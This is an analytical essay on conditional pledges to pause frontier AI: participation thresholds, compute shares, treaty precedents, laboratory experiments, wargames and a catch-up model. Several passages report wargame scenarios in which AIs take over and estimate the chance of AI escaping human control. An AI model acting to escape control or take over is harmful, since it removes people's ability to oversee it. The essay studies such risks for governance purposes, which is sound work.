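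In the assurance game, the remaining problem is trust. If nobody can check or enforce the pledge, each state must still be more than two-thirds sure that the other will pause before keeping its own pledge, just as if neither had signed. A signature is weak evidence that a state will pause, because a state that intends to race also gains if the other pauses (3 instead of 2) and so would sign too. Critics who call conditional pledges cheap talk are right about pledges that nobody can check or enforce, and inspection or a penalty is the remedy in both games.

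### Paying those who sign

Tabarrok's own contribution was the dominant assurance contract, which pays people for signing if too few others do. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good is worth $100 to each person and each contributes $80. If everyone must sign, a signer gains $20 when the contract succeeds and collects a bonus when it fails, so signing is the better choice whatever the others do. If the threshold is lower, Tabarrok finds that just enough people sign to produce the good and the rest free-ride.

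The bonus gives people who expect the contract to fail a reason to sign rather than stay out, because they collect it if the contract does fail. If enough of them sign, the contract succeeds. A common worry about conditional pledges is that companies will sign because they are sure the condition will never be met. Their motives do not matter if the pledge binds them, but if they can walk away from it, the sponsor is paying for promises they do not have to keep.

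The scheme can still fail. If signers would rather keep their money than have the good, the number of signatures in Tabarrok's model stops exactly one short of the threshold, and everyone who signed collects the bonus. An organiser also needs to know roughly how much people value the good. When valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time. For a pause, the bonus would have to exceed whatever a company loses by announcing that it is willing to stop, which could be a lot for a company about to sell shares.

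### Five holders and three thresholds

With more than two parties, somebody has to decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose five holders have 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent of the world's compute, and a pledge to pause takes effect when the signatories' combined share reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Who can block the pause alone | Most compute that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | The holders of 40, 20, 15 and 15 | 10 per cent |
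| 75 per cent | The holder of 40 | 25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Nobody | 50 per cent |

A high threshold protects signatories from pausing while a strong rival continues, but it gives almost every holder a veto, which it can use to demand concessions for its signature. A low threshold removes the vetoes but also much of the protection. At 50 per cent, the holders of 20, 15 and 15 per cent could be bound to pause while the largest holder carried on.

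Vetoes can also appear during the negotiations. If the holder of 40 per cent refuses to join a pledge with a 50 per cent threshold, the other four have 60 per cent and can spare only 10, so the holders of 20, 15 and 15 can each block it. With a 75 per cent threshold, any two of the four smaller holders can block the pledge even if the largest joins, except the holder of 10 with one of the holders of 15.

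PauseAI's 2024 proposal probably sets the highest participation threshold anyone has proposed for AI, since it requires a treaty signed by every UN member state. That would give a veto to well over a hundred governments with no frontier developer to restrain. The nuclear test-ban treaty needs ratification by only 44 named states to enter into force, and it still has not done so.

### Who holds the compute

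Published estimates of actual compute come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The last column gives each developer's share of the five-company total.

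| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

Compute is spread more evenly here than in the invented example, so more companies have a veto. At a 75 per cent threshold, either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could block a pause alone. At 90 per cent, any of the five could, because even without SpaceXAI, the smallest, the other four have only 89.96 per cent. That 0.04-point shortfall is too small to justify a veto when the estimate for Google DeepMind alone ranges from one million to two and a half million. Whoever certified that the threshold had been met would have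 to rule on numbers that only the companies know. Naming the companies that must sign would avoid disputes over those numbers.

The result changes again if the threshold applies to chip owners. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned roughly 25 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 per cent. A separate Epoch AI calculation puts their combined share at 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly count, since they rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. A pledge by owners would also cover much compute that isn't used for frontier AI. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the five developers in the table use only about 30 per cent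 of the world's AI compute.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute. A pledge could therefore cover 90 per cent without any Chinese signatory, although fear of China is the main reason American politicians give for not pausing. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, but doubts that smuggling reaches the millions of chips needed to close the gap. Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite their small share, so compute is a poor guide to whose participation matters. A threshold for a pause would need to require the participation of China, or at least its leading developers, as well as a percentage of compute.

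Shares also change quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. Treaties usually measure shares in a fixed past year, but for AI those figures would soon be out of date.

### Why large agreements tend to unravel

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or remain in one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no state gains by staying out or by breaking it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks how many countries can sustain cooperation through such a treaty in a prisoner's dilemma. He adds the demanding condition that countries must want to carry out the punishment they threaten. If they would rather overlook a defection or renegotiate, a potential defector will expect them to.

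Suppose there are five countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 10 but provides a benefit of 4 to every country, including itself. If only two restrain themselves, each gets 8 in benefits and loses 10, so both would rather stop. If three do, each gets 12 in benefits, for a net gain of 2. An agreement of three is stable because if one country leaves, the other two stop as well, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2. With four, each has a net gain of 6, but if one left, the other three would still be better off continuing, and the one that left would get 12 without restraining itself. So one leaves, and the agreement shrinks to three, although each country would have a net gain of 10 if all five joined.

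Now suppose restraint is worth only 2.1 to each country. All five must take part before anyone gains, so none can leave without ending the agreement. Full participation is stable, but it brings each country just 0.5. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can include nearly every country only when the total gains from cooperation are small, though the number of countries it can hold ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

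A pledge with a threshold of 100 per cent relies on the threat that everyone will go on racing if one party refuses. A party that doubts the threat may refuse because it expects the others to lower the threshold. The threat is easier to believe in an AI race than in Barrett's model, where the value to a country of its own restraint does not depend on what the others do. Developers that stayed paused while a strong rival raced could lose their lead, so they would have good reason to resume. They would have much less reason to resume if the holdout were years behind.

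Barrett also concludes that the main difficulty is getting countries to participate, because a treaty that can deter them from leaving can also deter them from cheating. The worst a cheating country can do is behave as if it had left. This reasoning assumes that the other parties detect the cheating. A secret training run could do more harm than an open withdrawal, because the other parties would continue to pause.

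### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties had participation thresholds and very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, it would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it by then. Enough had, and it took effect that day.

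The threshold allowed up to a third of consumption to remain outside the protocol, which used trade restrictions to bring in the rest. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later to ban products containing them. Each new member shrank the market for those outside, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join. Brack, writing about the trade restrictions, explains that they did not apply to a non-party if the parties determined that it was complying anyway.

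Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that parties to the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because, without the restrictions, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion to a fund by July 2007. He admits that the problem was unusually favourable to cooperation, since ozone loss was causing deaths from skin cancer, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. In terms of his earlier theory, countries would have wanted to carry out the punishment and had little to lose by joining. AI developers could still sell existing models during a pause, but they have no replacement product that would make the pause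 profitable.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions. According to the United Nations treaty record, it needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States withdrew its support in 2001. As UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explains, the treaty then could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had 17 per cent of the group's emissions. The United States' departure had given Russia a veto, as in the example with five holders.

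Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005 with 128 parties, but only thirty industrialised countries had binding targets, according to the UN climate secretariat's announcement, reprinted in Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005*. These targets were often easy to meet. Barrett reports that after the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan obtained generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks as a condition of ratifying. Russia had promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, and in 2005 it was already almost 29 per cent below them. Canada's target was harder, and its emissions were about 30 per cent above it.

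Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too many had to make 130 tonnes of extra cuts in the next period. But nobody could force a country to accept a limit for that period, so one that had missed its target could hold out for a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty, or miss its target again. Kyoto thus reached its participation threshold but, in Barrett's judgement, had no discernible effect on the climate. A pause could end up the same way if its organisers weakened its requirements to win the last few signatures.

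He is also sceptical of conditional offers. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax that would take effect only if the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto, European officials offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others matched it, and settled for 8 per cent. These offers bound nobody and carried no penalty for refusing, so they are a poor test of an enforceable assurance contract. But they suggest that governments rarely change course just because another government has promised to match them. Because the others refused, the offers also didn't show whether the Europeans would have kept their word.

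### Pledges designed for AI

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one developer's discovery would stop work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models.
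3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once it is safe enough by some agreed standard.

A dangerous model triggers the pause, but each developer stops knowing that the others have promised to stop too. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be and which other models count as similar. They want the threshold to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models. If the criteria are vague, companies could dispute them. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make such misuse harder.

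They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who decides.

| Version | Who checks that developers have stopped | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

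A contract would bind the companies, but a developer with a very profitable model could pay the fine and carry on, unless the fine rose with its revenue. Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what was desirable and what was achievable, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. An auditor could also certify that the condition is met, provided the companies give it enough access to find out. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work could also make it an illegal agreement between competitors.

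*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a conditional pledge for employees of AI companies rather than the companies. Each employee would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory signed. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal gives no values for N and K, and its author was looking for someone else to run the pledge.

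Requiring N signatures at every laboratory gives each laboratory's staff a veto. If too few people at DeepSeek signed, a thousand signatures at OpenAI would have no effect. The author recognises that Chinese researchers may face consequences beyond losing their jobs, and asks whether a version without them would be worthwhile. Researchers in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if fired. Using the same N for all seven laboratories would also require a much larger share of the staff to sign at a small laboratory than at a large one.

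The organisers would keep names secret until the condition was met, and publish only a count of signatories for each unnamed laboratory. Secrecy makes signing less risky, but it also makes the count harder to trust. Someone has to confirm that each signatory works where they claim to without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do that. Signatories could also withdraw if their circumstances changed, so the count might fall just as the condition was about to be met. A commenter objected that progress may depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The author replied that laboratories still needed their researchers, but that a walkout might soon no longer have a major impact.

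Campaigners have already launched a conditional pledge, though only to attend a demonstration. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects pledges to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. The page showed 1,056 pledges at the end of May 2026, about 1 per cent of the target. In August the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international pause, was still inviting people to sign.

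*Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* argues that "conditional kickstarters are cheap". Its author, who designed the pledge page, wanted to raise the count from 711 to over 1,000 so that people would start to think the march might happen. A low count discourages the people who could raise it. One reader found it hard to commit to an unknown date, even with a month's notice. The designer expected most people who signed to mean only that they would try to come. Another reader suggested a threshold of 10,000, but a third was willing to fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 and not for one of 10,000. Lowering the threshold might lose some of the people who had already signed.

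## Experiments on thresholds and conditional cooperation

Economists test theories of cooperation by paying people to play games. Most of the experiments below grew out of research on climate change, though their instructions often don't mention the climate. In these experiments, as in an AI pause, all members of a group must hold back to avoid a disaster that would hit them all.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

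Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known game of this kind, the collective-risk dilemma, in 2008. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six people start with €40 each and play ten rounds, giving €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each round. If the fund reaches €120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

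If the players split the target equally, each gives €20 and is certain to keep €20. If nobody gives, each player keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. A group that cares only about money should therefore pay when the risk is 90 per cent, yet even then only about half the groups reached the target. Across the whole experiment, most groups missed it.

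The game is easier for cooperative players than an AI race would be, because they can make up for a holdout and developers that pause cannot. If one of the six players gives nothing, the other five can still reach €120 by giving €24 each.

Later experiments changed the players' starting money and what they could tell each other. The 2018 study that describes Milinski's game also ran it with unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, and found that the inequality led players to divide the effort unfairly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages helped by making cooperative players less likely to give up when the group fell behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

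### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall.

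This is an assurance game. Excluding the separate €20, each player ends with €12.50 if everyone buys 15 chips. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each ends with €2.75, because the group misses the target. If nobody buys any, each player ends with a €4 loss.

Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. In some groups the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In others the number of chips needed was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had bought their chips.

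| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought | Players who bought fewer than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| Chips needed | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for triggering it made cooperation collapse. When the number of chips needed to prevent the disaster could be anything from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also paid each player its usual €0.05. A player who bought a €1 chip therefore got back only €0.20, while the ten players together got €2. This turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the expected disaster was just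 as bad as before.

AI developers are more like the players who didn't know how many chips they needed. Nobody knows at what capability AI would escape human control, so one more model may seem to add only a little risk. Agreeing on a red line would not solve this on its own. Students facing an uncertain threshold could propose any target, and they proposed 166 chips on average, but they then bought only about half of what they had pledged.

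Better knowledge of the threshold might help, but the uncertainty would have to shrink a lot. With these payoffs, a player gains from buying the last €1 chip only if the uncertain range is narrower than about 16 chips, and in the experiment it was 100. A 2025 review of the evidence in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that groups in later experiments also coordinate well around a known threshold and badly around an uncertain one, but that people still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A vague fear of catastrophe may therefore produce some restraint, though not enough to prevent one.

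The participation threshold in a conditional pledge is a different kind of threshold, because its organisers choose it and can announce it exactly. Developers can learn from it how many others will pause, but not how much danger they would avoid by pausing. Even when players knew the threshold, a single member could make a group fail. In both groups that failed when nothing was uncertain, one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

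### Letting people set their own conditions

An ordinary assurance contract sets one participation threshold for everyone. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) lets each person choose their own. Everyone sends a message of the form "I will contribute if at least k people contribute in total", and the rules bind those whose conditions can all be met at once.

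Suppose two people in a group of five refuse to contribute. If the other three each offer to contribute as long as at least three people do, all three contribute, but if one of them requires four, nobody does. People take no risk when they require enough contributors to make their own contribution worthwhile. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people keep to such safe offers and revise them whenever they can do better, the group can settle only on efficient outcomes, in which no change could help one member without hurting another.

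This could suit the pledge to march against superintelligence, since each supporter could set their own threshold and the organisers would not have to guess the best one. It suits governments less well, because they care more about who joins a pause than about how many do. The proof also assumes that people can revise their offers repeatedly, but a developer that pauses at the wrong moment may not get another chance.

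Refund bonuses, Tabarrok's method of rewarding people who sign contracts that fail, have also been tested in the laboratory. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), the bonus is proportional to each person's pledge. For example, five people might each value a public good at 100, when it costs 400 to provide. If the fundraising fails, they all get their money back plus 20 per cent. Whenever the total looks likely to fall short, someone can earn more by pledging more, which pushes the total towards the target. In theory, the group always reaches the target and the sponsor never pays a bonus, provided the bonuses cannot exceed the good's net value, which is 100 here.

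In practice, many crowdfunding campaigns fail because everyone waits for others to contribute first. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, therefore offered refund bonuses for early contributions, and more campaigns succeeded. Someone organising a pause could also offer a bonus for early pledges. But a crowdfunding donor risks only a small sum, which the organiser can return in full, while nobody can give a developer back the lead it lost while waiting to find out whether the others had really stopped.

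### One rule for all or separate promises

Negotiators also have to decide what kind of promise to ask for. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three options in an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. They played five times in groups of four, with new partners every time, and earned an average of €19.91 for about 90 minutes.

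In the main version the four players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a shared project. Each unit that a player invested returned between 0.4 and 0.8 units to that player and 2.2 to the group as a whole, up to a limit. Players thus had a selfish reason to invest nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Those who chose to take part in negotiations had three minutes to make proposals under one of three rules:

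- Separate promises: each player commits to an amount of their own choosing.
- A tailored deal: the players must agree unanimously on a list of amounts, one for each of them.
- A uniform minimum: each player proposes one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal binds all who take part.

The table shows average investment by all players, including those who stayed out of the negotiations, as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

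| Rule | Took part (binding version) | Invested when promises were binding | Invested when they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate promises | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored deal | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The uniform minimum works like a conditional pledge. A player who proposes a high figure takes no risk, because a lower proposal from anyone else would reduce the figure for everybody. If the player's own proposal is the lowest, raising it makes all the others invest more too. Separate promises don't link one player's investment to another's in this way.

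Tailored deals failed for a different reason. Only 43 per cent of those negotiations reached agreement, although the resulting deals were ambitious. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players the same money and the same benefits, tailored deals did about as well as the uniform minimum (58 and 57 per cent), since equal shares were then the obvious answer. The United States and China differ greatly, so a formula that set a separate limit on AI development for each country might take a long time to negotiate. "Everyone stops" is simpler, but a country that was ahead would give up more than one that was behind.

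Enforcement helped most where the promises were already reciprocal. It raised investment by 31 percentage points under the uniform minimum and by only 11 under separate promises. Without enforcement, players who made separate promises pledged 65 per cent of the ideal amount and invested 34 per cent. Purely selfish players would have invested nothing, so unenforced promises did have some effect. A state considering a pause would still have to worry that other states would do only about half of what they pledged.

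Under the uniform minimum, the lowest proposal sets the level for all, so one unwilling party can keep it low for everyone. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore think it may be better to start with a club of the main players and bring in others later with rewards and penalties. They also report that other experiments have had mixed results on whether people join such coalitions voluntarily. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, by Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, is one of the less controlled studies that Schmidt and Ockenfels think support reciprocal commitments. It made the comparison with participants acting as national delegates instead of anonymously at computer terminals.

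### Experts playing companies and governments

Because researchers assign laboratory participants to treatments at random, they can be fairly confident that an uncertain threshold or a uniform rule caused the difference they observed. They can be much less confident that governments would react as strongly, since a student who misjudged the others in Magdeburg lost a few euros, while a president who did so might lose a war. A president would also have advisers, voters and intelligence reports to consider. Simulation games involve people who know the real institutions, but they have very little experimental control.

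*Intelligence Rising*, created by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, Shahar Avin and others, is the longest-running of these games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

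The moderator's ruling shows how hard it is to learn from such a game what a real government would do, since the players chose the export ban but the organisers decided its effects. The facilitators' published lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play are reflections on their own experience. They are more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked than for estimating how often rivals would agree to slow down.

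Organisers can also determine the outcome through the roles they assign. One participant described two exercises run by the AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" scenario. In the first, the instructions made the American president competent and very worried about AI, and the United States led an international pause. China accepted because its alternative was to lose the race, and humanity easily kept control. In the second, China had the competent and worried leader, while the American side behaved as the organisers expected it to in reality. China had less compute and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned, so there was no pause and the AIs took over.

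Two games are weak evidence, particularly because the first assumed a president who wanted to pause. But they suggest a limit to the argument that China has the stronger incentive to accept a mutual halt because it is behind. A country that is behind may be glad to join a pause but unable to start one. The player also reported that the second scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and that one organiser thought China could have pushed harder for a deal.

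In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes another AI Futures Project game, in which he played the AI and each half-hour round stood for a few months. He points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could. A pause that holds against a human playing the AI might therefore fail against a real superintelligence.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which the research organisation RAND tried to find out what American officials would advise the president. Participants, acting as the president's advisers, first learned that China had begun a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold and asked for government support.

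The participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, both of which would speed up American AI. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or accelerate at home, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. This fits the theory that fear of catastrophe can turn a race into an assurance game. But China's moves were scripted, so the exercise could not test whether China would have answered an American offer of restraint with one of its own.

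*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which timing was the main obstacle. Governments needed international cooperation to handle models that crossed borders, but their negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The governments also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Both problems are reasons to settle the terms of a conditional pledge, including who may inspect whom, before anyone needs to use it.

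## Estimates of how fast a non-participant would catch up

The catch-up time limits how long a leader can pause alone and determines how quickly the parties to a mutual pause would have to notice cheating. Nobody has observed it, because no leader has paused for long enough. Researchers can measure the capability lag, which is how far behind the follower is now, but they have to estimate how fast the follower would advance once the leader paused.

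### Measured lags in late 2026

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough measure of how far behind China is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

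A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops whenever a better model comes out, so it depends partly on the measurement date. It also overstates the developer's own lag. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi on 23 October, when by Raschka's method it was only 52 days behind.

Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In October, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise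 caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The two methods are nearly the same, so the estimates probably differ mainly because Epoch AI's covers cybersecurity. On its general index, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January, which is much closer to Raschka's result. The two estimates also used different models, because Epoch AI made its cybersecurity estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

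The estimated lag depends on the kind of test, even within cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, against older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on short, specific tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it uses fewer tests. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers training their models to do well on public benchmarks would produce this difference.

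Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A pause would stop work on those models too, and the gap between the best private American and Chinese models could be larger or smaller than the public gap. None of these measurements isolates skill at AI research, which matters most for a pause because a developer whose models are good at it can speed up its own progress.

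### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lag

Part of a follower's progress comes from the diffusion of the leader's advances. Once the leader halts, it stops producing new things to learn, and the follower gradually uses up what is left. The follower then has to close the rest of the gap through its own research.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two countries, puts these two sources of progress into one equation:

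follower's speed = a × e^(γt) × φ + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research and the second is diffusion.

- F and F_B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. The scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, measured at capability 0.
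- e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity as the follower adds compute. It doubles every year.
- φ is the help that researchers get from their own AI models. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion stops when the follower draws level.

Suppose for simplicity that the follower's own research never speeds up. The follower is six months, or 100 points, behind the leader and keeping pace, so it gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. Then the leader halts. Diffusion still closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month, but that adds fewer points as the gap shrinks. The follower gains 69 points in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31, so it takes twelve months to close a six-month lag.

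Gan shows that in this simplified case the ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion when the leader halted. If u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at that point, the ratio is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. The table applies this formula to lags of three and six months, which roughly match the two measurements from late 2026.

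| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time with a three-month lag | Catch-up time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 50 per cent | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80 per cent | 6.0 months | 12.1 months |
| 90 per cent | 7.7 months | 15.4 months |

The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer the leader can pause without being caught. People who say that Chinese developers mostly copy American ones therefore have less reason to fear a short American pause than people who think China could reach the frontier by itself.

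Growing compute has the opposite effect. A follower that keeps adding chips, and whose better models help with its research, speeds up while the leader stands still. Gan's full model includes both effects.

### Where the twelve months come from

In Gan's main scenario, the leader halts just as its AI becomes able to automate machine learning engineering. The follower is six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch up. The 12 months was an input to the model, not a result.

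| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 0 to 1 on the capability scale at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 per cent | AI Futures Project |
| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project, which suggests 4 to 8 |
| Catch-up time after a halt | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
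| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the speed | Gan's assumption |
| Share of progress from diffusion | 81 per cent | Follows from the figures above |

Gan describes the AI Futures Project's values as judgements and the whole calibration as an illustration. The 81 per cent is the amount of diffusion that makes a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time. In the simplified version, a four-month lag would imply 94 per cent and an eight-month lag 58 per cent. The model adds no support for the 12-month figure and is more useful for working out what follows if that figure is true.

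A leader can therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. If it spends the time on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country falls from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. When both countries pause for 12 months, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent, but a mutual pause can continue for longer, and after 24 months the chance falls to 7 per cent.

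These results depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both countries' programmes, for example by using its AI to stop the other's. If the slower country's programme instead runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent after the 12-month unilateral pause and 79 per cent after the 24-month mutual one. In that case, neither pause does much good unless the follower's own safety work improves.

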